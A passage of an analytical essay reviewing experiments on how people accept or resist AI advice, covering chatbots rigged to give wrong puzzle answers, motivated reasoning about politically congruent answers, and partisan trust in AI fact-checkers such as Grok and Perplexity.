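An earlier experiment on radiologists did compare performance with and without bad advice, though the advice did not come from a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

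The radiologists were equipped to catch the errors, since they had the image in front of them and could usually rate it correctly. But rating a mammogram takes judgment, and they had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, which gave a radiologist who was unsure some reason to defer to the system.

### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

The most direct experiments on chatbots use puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose that AI now acts as a "System 3", which works outside the brain alongside intuition and deliberation. They call uncritical reliance on it "cognitive surrender". Ordinary advice-taking could produce the same results, so the experiments are informative whether or not AI should count as a third system.

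Participants typed solutions to seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, for instance, a faulty chatbot would answer ten cents and give a reason.

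In Study 1, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others could use one, and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including puzzles on which they didn't open it.

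The follow rate for wrong answers overstates the harm, because the chatbot's mistakes were ones that people often make on their own. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles. If access affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, seeing a wrong answer turned a correct solution into an error in about 27 of every 100 cases, on balance (14.3 / 0.528). Most of the other people who followed a wrong answer would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. By the same calculation, seeing a right answer turned an error into a correct solution in about 46 of every 100 cases.

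Access to this chatbot therefore did no harm on average. The chatbot gave right and wrong answers equally often, and people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, against 46% for those without. If people's behaviour stayed the same, access would raise average accuracy on these puzzles as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. This threshold is low because the unaided group did badly, and it would be higher among people who were good at the task.

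Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers. Still, a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

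### The argument for inattention

Shaw and Nave's results support the inattention account only if several things are true:

1. People could have caught the chatbot's errors by thinking about them.
2. People who followed a wrong answer didn't think about it much.
3. More effort makes people reject more wrong answers.
4. People withheld that effort because they dislike effort, rather than because they believed the chatbot was reliable.

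The number of people who could have caught the errors depends on the task. Skitka's students noticed 97% of the critical events without an aid, and the radiologists rated about four in five mammograms correctly without a wrong suggestion. On the puzzles, people without a chatbot were wrong more often than right. But in Study 3, unaided accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% when participants received a bonus and feedback, so some of those errors came from a lack of effort or practice.

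The evidence that people didn't think is weaker, because Shaw and Nave infer surrender from people's final answers. Across their studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but some people may have examined the chatbot's explanation and found it persuasive.

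At least some participants checked the chatbot's answers. In Study 1, participants overrode 20.2% of wrong answers but only 7.3% of right ones, which couldn't have happened if they had all followed the chatbot blindly. A record of what people read, or how long they spent on an answer before adopting it, would be better evidence of inattention than their final answers.

### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

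If a lack of thought makes people follow wrong answers, a deadline should make them follow more, and a reason to be accurate should make them follow fewer. Shaw and Nave tested both predictions. In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 450 people did the same task without a deadline. About half of them received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

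| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Study 2, no deadline | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The deadline made thinking harder. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with a deadline didn't follow more wrong answers from the chatbot, and they consulted it about as often as people with unlimited time. The deadline also had no statistically reliable effect on how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

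A defender of the inattention account could reply that people who open the chatbot have mostly stopped thinking already, so a deadline can't reduce their thinking much further. That may be true, but if so, a result the account failed to predict no longer counts against it.

Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis finds more surrender under time pressure, with an odds ratio of 3.19, but the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). The odds ratio also leaves out people who overrode a wrong answer but failed to solve the puzzle, comparing those who followed the wrong answer only with those who overrode it and succeeded. Under the deadline, successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while unsuccessful ones rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. So most of the change was among people who rejected the chatbot's answer and then had trouble solving the puzzle themselves.

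When people are in a hurry, how well they do can depend heavily on whether the chatbot is right. Under the deadline, participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who used it at most once solved 34.0%. Participants chose how often to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The bonus and feedback were a much better test of effort than the deadline, and the results favour the inattention account. Participants given the bonus and feedback overrode 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had merely lost trust in the chatbot, they should have followed fewer of both.

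Wrong answers still lowered accuracy a lot. Participants with the bonus and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot but only 45.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 18.7 points. The control group lost 11.7 points, falling from 42.4% to 30.7%. The motivated participants rejected more wrong answers, but they also had more correct solutions to lose. With access to a chatbot that was right half the time, they solved 63.3% of puzzles, no better than without it. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so these comparisons are rough.

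Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so it is hard to tell what changed people's behaviour. The bonus gives people a reason to think, while the feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes and helps them learn the kind of trick the puzzles use. To separate these effects, experiments need to vary only the stakes, or let people answer "I don't know".

Shaw and Nave argue that if people's deference depended mainly on how accurate they thought the chatbot was, feedback should have weakened it. Participants still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, so Shaw and Nave think the deference involved more than ordinary trust. But participants could consult the chatbot on only six puzzles. Someone who used it for half of them saw three answers, perhaps one or two of them wrong, which is little evidence against any good experience they had already had with ChatGPT.

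### Trust and the taste for thinking

In research on headlines, much of the evidence for inattention came from correlations with CRT scores. Shaw and Nave couldn't use the scores this way because the CRT puzzles were the task itself, so a participant's score depended partly on what the chatbot said. They measured need for cognition instead, along with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and trust in AI.

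Trust was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust (a typical distance from the average). At that rate, an 80% chance of following it would become roughly 93%. People with more trust also consulted the chatbot more often. In Study 2, trust again strongly predicted both consulting the chatbot and following it.

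The results for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were much less consistent. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition did better on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. But they also consulted it less, and among people who did consult it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its answer. The estimated odds ratio was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51), so a sizeable effect in either direction is still possible. Need for cognition seems to have protected people partly by making them less likely to consult the chatbot. In Study 2, it again did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot's answer, and its link with consulting the chatbot was not statistically significant either.

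Need for cognition did matter when Shaw and Nave pooled 9,593 trials from 1,372 people, including a small online group added to Study 1. Among people who consulted a wrong answer, each standard-deviation increase in need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following it rather than overriding it and solving the puzzle. The larger sample could have revealed an effect that the separate studies were too small to detect. But the pooled measure also requires a correct solution, so it reflects skill at puzzles as well as willingness to question the chatbot.

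The results for fluid intelligence were also mixed. It strongly predicted resistance to wrong answers in Study 1 and in the pooled data, but had no reliable link with following in Study 2. These results don't support a simple claim that careful or clever people are safe from a chatbot's errors.

The need for closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, may also matter. In Study 1, people who scored higher on it were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11), although they didn't consult the chatbot more or do measurably worse on the puzzles. In Skitka's airplane scenario, closed-mindedness, one part of the same questionnaire, correlated modestly (0.26) with following the computer. This was the only significant correlation among many personality measures, so it may be a coincidence.

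The strong results for trust fit the reasoned trust account better than the inattention account. Skitka found something similar among the students with an automated aid. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44, while those who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the tasks obeyed more. But an inflated view of the aid's accuracy can't explain why students obeyed most of its wrong instructions, because on average they underestimated it. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

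Neither set of correlations shows what caused what. Like Yazan and colleagues, both Skitka and Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the task, so relying on the machine may have raised the trust people reported. Shaw and Nave's questionnaire also measured trust in AI in general, not trust in this chatbot on this kind of puzzle.

Following the chatbot could have been a reasonable bet for many participants. Suppose someone expected it to be wrong one time in five, roughly the share of GPT-4o's everyday responses in which OpenAI found a major false claim. They would expect to solve 80% of the puzzles by following every answer, far more than the 46% that people solved alone. Even with the 20-cent bonus, and leaving out the lottery, a check that caught every error would earn them only 4 cents more on average (0.2 × 20), the pay for 12 seconds of work at $12 an hour.

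But some of these puzzles take less than 12 seconds to check. The bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, needs only a quick sum. People who skipped such an easy check probably weren't weighing whether it was worth the effort, so inattention explains their behaviour better than trust does. For harder puzzles, or for people who didn't know how to test an answer, trust is an equally good explanation.

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave's participants followed about four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, such as one about the price of a ball. Political motives can't explain this, because the answers had no bearing on any party or group loyalty. The puzzles don't show how much more readily people would accept an error that favoured their own side.

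## Motivated acceptance: answers that suit the user's side

People care about the answers to many of the questions they ask chatbots, such as whether immigrants commit more crime, whether a mole looks dangerous, or whether they can claim a new laptop against tax. Someone who hopes for one answer may accept it as soon as it appears and look for faults in any other. Acceptance is motivated when that hope causes it, so that the user would have been more sceptical of the opposite answer on equally good evidence.

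### Belief, group and personal interest

An answer may match what the user already believes. It may also favour the user's group, as when a chatbot tells a Democrat that Democratic governors create more jobs, or serve a personal interest, as when it tells a freelancer that a laptop is tax-deductible. Answers that match the user's beliefs or favour their group are called congruent answers.

Accepting an answer that matches a belief isn't necessarily motivated, because people hold many beliefs they would gladly give up. Someone convinced that a lump is cancer hopes to be wrong, so if a chatbot tells them it is harmless, the answer contradicts their belief but is the one they want. Such questions would make good tests, because belief would lead the person to doubt the answer and hope would lead them to accept it. Belief and hope are much harder to separate on political questions, where they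 usually favor the same answer.

### Two users without a motive

Suppose Anna and Ben ask a chatbot whether crime fell in a city after it hired more police. Both think the chatbot is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Anna starts out 70% sure that crime fell and Ben 30% sure. The chatbot answers that crime fell.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives their new beliefs. In 100 cases like Anna's, crime fell in 70. The chatbot would correctly report a fall in 56 of those and wrongly report one in 6 of the other 30. So when it reports a fall, it is right in 56 cases out of 62, and Anna should now be 90% sure. In 100 cases like Ben's, the chatbot would report a fall correctly 24 times and wrongly 14 times, so he should be 63% sure.

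If both accept an answer only when they are at least 75% sure of it, Anna accepts this one and Ben doesn't. A researcher who counted acceptances would conclude that people favour congruent answers, although neither Anna nor Ben wants a particular answer to be true.

A test of motive therefore has to compare how far people move, and percentage points are the wrong unit for this. Ben moved further than Anna in points, but the chatbot's answer had the same effect on both users' odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

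| | Belief before | Belief after | Points gained | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 90% | 20 | 2.33 | 9.33 |
| Ben | 30% | 63% | 33 | 0.43 | 1.71 |

Both users' odds rose fourfold, because they think the chatbot is four times as likely to be right as wrong (80 / 20).

Suppose Ben wants the claim to be false. He might treat the unwelcome answer as if the chatbot were right only 60% of the time. His odds would then rise by a factor of 1.5, leaving him 39% sure. Had the chatbot answered that crime did not fall, he might have treated it as right 80% of the time, which would have cut his odds to a quarter and taken him from 30% to 10%. A test of motive checks whether welcome answers change people's odds by a larger factor than unwelcome ones.

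### Unequal movement can be innocent too

Even unequal factors don't prove a motive, because users rarely know how accurate a chatbot is on a subject and may judge it by its answers. Suppose Anna and Ben have no preference about crime, and both see an even chance that the chatbot is good at crime statistics (right 95% of the time) or poor at them (right 65% of the time). They still expect it to be right 80% of the time, so its first answer moves them as much as before. But Anna found that answer plausible and now puts the chance that the chatbot is good at 55%, while Ben found it implausible and puts the chance at 42%. The next answer on the subject will therefore change Anna's odds by a factor of 4.4 and Ben's by only 3.5. The gap will widen if the chatbot keeps agreeing with Anna and contradicting Ben. In a long experiment, this reasoned trust could look just like motivated reasoning.

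Users may also discount a chatbot's answers because they expect it to be slanted. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), brief messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs.

People don't follow Bayes' rule closely even when they have nothing at stake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate, from photographs of 160 faces, the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave its answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the AI's answer.

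When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than one percentage point on average. When they were at most 10% sure and the AI answered "Over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Participants who leaned only slightly one way moved less when the AI contradicted them, by about 8 points.

Bayes' rule predicts almost the reverse. The AI labelled about 83% of the over-21s correctly and mislabelled about 30% of the under-21s, so its "Over 21" label should multiply the odds that a person is over 21 by about 2.8. That would raise an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%, but an estimate of 45% to about 69%. Kovach and colleagues gave half the participants these accuracy figures, which made little difference to how they revised their beliefs.

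Participants had no reason to hope that a stranger was over 21, so the results show how unevenly people can revise their beliefs without a political or personal motive. They also show that people will revise a belief a lot when an AI contradicts it, even if they seemed sure of it. To find evidence of motive, a researcher would have to show that people revise equally firm beliefs less than this on questions they care about.

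### A second opinion on someone else's symptoms

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues controlled whether an AI agreed with the user. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of patients, each with three possible diagnoses. Participants chose a diagnosis for each patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, presented as an AI's, and answered again. The researchers had written a recommendation for every diagnosis, so they could make the AI agree with each participant on four cases and disagree on the other four.

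Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Agreement raised their average confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the frequent changes in diagnosis as a sign that people relied too much on the AI, and the uneven shifts in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief.

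Unbiased reasoning could also produce these confidence ratings. Suppose a participant gives her favourite diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. She thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis. If the AI agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 75%. If it names another diagnosis, her original choice falls to 33% and the AI's choice rises to 50%. She should then switch, and she will be as confident in the new diagnosis as she was in the old one. The participants' average confidence followed much the same pattern, rising after agreement and staying level after contradiction.

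Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that the difference remained when they looked only at trials in which people kept their first diagnosis. People who kept it after the AI contradicted them lost 0.36 points of confidence, much less than people gained when the AI agreed. But those who kept it were probably the ones who trusted the AI least, and someone who doubts the AI has less reason to lose confidence when it disagrees. A better test would ask participants how likely they think each of the three diagnoses is, before and after they see the AI's answer.

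This experiment can't separate motive from prior belief, because it gave participants almost no reason to want a particular answer. They had made their guesses moments earlier, about strangers, and had no group loyalty or health of their own at stake. At most, they may have wanted their first guesses to be right. People asking about their own symptoms might be more reluctant to give up a diagnosis they hope for or fear. They might also trust what they feel in their bodies over the AI's answer.

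The result still matters for uncritical acceptance, because agreement makes people more confident even when they and the AI are both wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite work on pathologists in which an AI's estimate reinforced the doctors' own mistakes, which the researchers called "false confirmation". Follow rates don't capture this harm, because the user's answer was already wrong and doesn't change. The harm may also be common. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that in 28.7% of responses the AI agreed with people and their belief grew stronger, compared with 21.0% in which they switched to the AI's opposing view.

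### A low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name

Stereotypes are a harder case because they combine a belief about a group with feelings towards it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) define "selective adherence" as following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. They tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands.

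Participants imagined sitting on a school board and having to dismiss one of three new teachers. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the scores or the evaluations.

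In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table gives the share who followed the score and let that teacher go. The figures for names cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
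|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not varied | not varied |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less. Few people followed either, although participants in other experiments accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason is that the contradicting evidence was beside the score, in plain words. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that participants in 2020 and 2021 also had little experience of accurate AI, unlike pilots, who use reliable automation every day.

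Study 2 did find selective adherence, but the evidence is thin. The difference between 8.6% and 12.3% amounts to about a dozen people. It is statistically significant only because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted its direction in advance (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided one). It also came mostly from participants who saw the consultants' scores, where the Moroccan name raised the share from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among those who saw the algorithm's scores, the share rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The contrast between these groups could be due to chance, but the study still provides little evidence that people followed an algorithm selectively.

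Study 2 also doesn't separate motive from prior belief. A participant might have wanted to get rid of a Moroccan-Dutch colleague and used the score as an excuse. Another might have felt no hostility but held a prejudiced belief that Moroccan-Dutch teachers do worse, and so found a low score more credible. The score might also not have mattered. The teacher with the lowest score always had the Moroccan name, so participants who would have dismissed her whatever her score also counted as following the advice. A comparison group that saw no scores would have shown how many participants would have dismissed her anyway.

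The difference was reversed among the civil servants in Study 3. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of foreign descent. A third of the participants mentioned the case when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked them for an example of a public body using algorithms.

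Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they accept that some may have wanted to look fair in a government-linked survey. Both explanations involve a motive that worked against the stereotype. But civil servants may also have learned that official risk scores can be unfair to minorities, which would be a sound reason to discount a low score for a teacher named El Amrani. The experiment can't show which of these mattered.

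### Political news with an AI's verdict attached

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi of Luiss University in Rome tested whether an AI's verdict makes people less biased about political news. Seventy-six participants gave their views on immigration, economic policy, LGBT rights, and the EU and NATO. They then judged 30 short news items true or false in three rounds of ten. People wrote the false items in the first round, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other two. In the last round, each item came with an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true. Manghi paid €5 for a correct answer on one randomly chosen item per round, so participants had a reason to be accurate.

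The AI's estimates didn't detectably improve accuracy. Participants judged 81.8% of items correctly in the first round, 83.8% in the second and 80.4% in the third, when the estimates were on the screen. Throughout, they tended to accept false items that suited their views and reject true ones that didn't. Across the three rounds, a person at the extreme of an issue scale was 7.8 percentage points more likely than a neutral person to misjudge an item when their politics favoured the wrong answer. This gap was 6.3 points in the first round and about 15 in the third.

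Manghi's experiment found bias in how people judged the news, but no solid evidence that they used the AI's estimates when they liked them and ignored the rest. There was a hint that estimates pointing to the right answer helped less when people's politics favoured the wrong one, but it faded once Manghi allowed for differences between the news items. Participants made more mistakes when the AI's estimate was close to 50%, regardless of their politics.

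Manghi also acknowledges that the design can't separate motive from prior belief. People might misjudge items because they want them to be true, because they interpret ambiguous stories in light of what they already think, or because they check congruent items less carefully. The increase in the third round is also hard to interpret because every participant did the rounds in the same order and the third used different stories. Tiredness or the choice of items could have contributed, although the result remained when Manghi adjusted for topic and for each item's position within its round.

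The Luiss participants answered each item only once, so any change in their views is unknown. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) measured such change in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a fact-checking chatbot, and rated it again.

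When the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by about one point (0.93 in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second). When it correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85. When its verdict was wrong, trust in true headlines fell by about a point, and trust in false ones rose by 0.45 and 0.27. He and colleagues conclude that these shifts largely happened whether or not the news suited the reader's politics. If people had mainly been protecting their side, unwelcome verdicts should have moved them much less.

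The second experiment contains a possible exception. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader, as motivated reasoning predicts. But their coefficient for political distance is positive, which by their own definitions would mean trust fell less for headlines favouring the other side. They report the effect only for that experiment, so it deserves little weight.

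Measuring movement on a five-point scale doesn't fully solve the problem of prior beliefs either. A reader who gives a headline the lowest credibility rating can't lower it further, while one who gives it the highest can lower it by four points. Readers usually find headlines that favour their own side more credible initially, so their ratings of false ones have further to fall, which could hide a real reluctance to give them up. Asking for percentages, as Kovach and colleagues did, would let researchers compare changes in odds.

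### When people like a chatbot that disagrees with them

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots among individuals*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) expected people who believe in conspiracy theories to be the least likely to trust a chatbot that shows them mainstream news. Their "Infobot" offered eight articles about climate change, four giving the mainstream view and four giving alternative views, such as claims of a secret agenda. Participants read summaries of at least four and then rated the chatbot.

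Believers trusted it more than non-believers did. In the first study, trust averaged 5.48 on a seven-point scale among 84 people who believed in many kinds of conspiracy and 4.39 among 93 who didn't. In the second study, trust averaged 5.54 among 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change and 4.54 among 35 who didn't.

Motivated reasoning is one explanation, since conspiracy believers may have enjoyed seeing their side get equal space with the mainstream. But Dubey and colleagues point out that many believers think the media suppress alternative views, which gives them a reason to regard a source that presents both sides as more honest. The study can't separate the effect of this prior belief from that of the motive. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which could raise their scores for both conspiracy belief and trust.

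The evidence from reading times is inconclusive. In the first study, believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream articles, which Dubey and colleagues suggest may reflect motivated reasoning. But believers also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, and they chose alternative articles about as often as non-believers did. Motivated reasoning could make people skim an unwelcome article to avoid it or study it closely to find faults, so both shorter and longer reading times would be consistent with it.

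Infobot also presented articles for people to choose from instead of giving its own answers, so trusting it didn't mean accepting a claim. A believer could have rated it highly while rejecting every mainstream article it offered. The study is evidence about which tools people welcome, and only indirectly about whether they accept answers uncritically.

People choosing an adviser don't always want agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite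 option. Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases.

This is evidence against the simple view that people look for a machine that tells them what they want to hear. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire about values and didn't ask participants what they wanted to do. Someone whose answers put security first might still have hoped for permission to take the residency.

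## Whose side the chatbot seems to be on

Users may accept or reject an answer because of the politics they attribute to the chatbot. A chatbot is a congruent source if the user perceives it as being on their political side. The same chatbot can therefore be a congruent source for one Democrat and a neutral one for another.

A chatbot that seems to be on the user's side sometimes gives unwelcome answers. For example, a Republican may ask a chatbot she considers conservative whether a Republican senator's claim is true and learn that it is false. A chatbot with no declared side can also give welcome answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project found in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when its memory of past chats was on.

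Users may confuse which side a chatbot represents with whether it agrees with them, even when experimenters vary the two separately. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that represented Democrats or Republicans and either agreed or disagreed with them. In two of the four combinations, more than a third of participants misjudged whether the chatbot had mostly agreed with them.

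### The neutral machine

Partisans often trust a fact-check when it helps their party and distrust it when it hurts. Researchers hoped fact-checks from a machine would avoid this problem, because many people assume machines are more objective than humans. Psychologists call this assumption the machine heuristic.

Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, showed people fact-checks about COVID-19 and attributed them to human experts, an AI or a consensus of users. Party loyalty had less effect on how credible people found the fact-checks when they were attributed to an AI than when they were attributed to human experts. But attributing them to user consensus also reduced the bias, so some of the effect may have come from removing the experts rather than from special faith in AI.

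People can think a machine is unbiased without trusting it more. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, readers thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. According to Penn State, participants in a fact-checking study by Mengqi Liao and colleagues assumed AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and the two beliefs offset each other.

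More recent experiments have had conflicting results on who responds to an "AI" label. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people. In some cases, Republicans thought a fact-check was less politically biased when they knew AI had helped to produce it. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. On average across all types, fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

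University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes nearly the opposite result. Shan, Thatcher and Wattal showed 370 social media users in the US and UK true and false posts with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check, or none. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and put more weight on the news outlet's reputation.

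Hegemann's experiment counted reactions, reposts and comments, whereas Shan and colleagues asked people how believable a post was and whether they would discuss or share it. Shan and colleagues also used news from 2020 and 2022, mostly before chatbots were common. Neither experiment shows how people respond to a chatbot whose politics they think they know.

### Grok and Perplexity

On the social media site X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Two such chatbots are Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots.

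People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a thread about the paper, Rand puts the partisan gap at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity.

Grok and the other bot were both more likely to rate a post as inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans who chose Grok did not always get the verdicts they might have hoped for. The choice of bot could still matter, because when both rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

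Users had little reason to prefer either bot for its accuracy. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, a gap too small to mean much with so few posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether people believe chatbots' answers, which records of who asks which bot can't show. Fact-checks from the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

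The neutral-machine effect therefore seems to hold for some chatbots but not others. People can still see an unnamed AI, or one with no strong political reputation, as neutral, but not Grok once they know its name. The partisan split doesn't establish a motive, since the two parties may hold different prior beliefs about how accurate Grok is. It also doesn't show whether Democrats trusted Grok too little or Republicans trusted it too much.

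### A warning about ChatGPT

People associate Grok with many things, including Musk, X and their own experience with it. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University isolated political reputation by changing what people had just read about ChatGPT. In their experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warnings of bias made ChatGPT's corrections less persuasive.

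The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, a ChatGPT model, over three rounds of messages. The model had hidden instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

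Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, but not in which direction. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's views. The last group read the same warning plus facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of the two men together.

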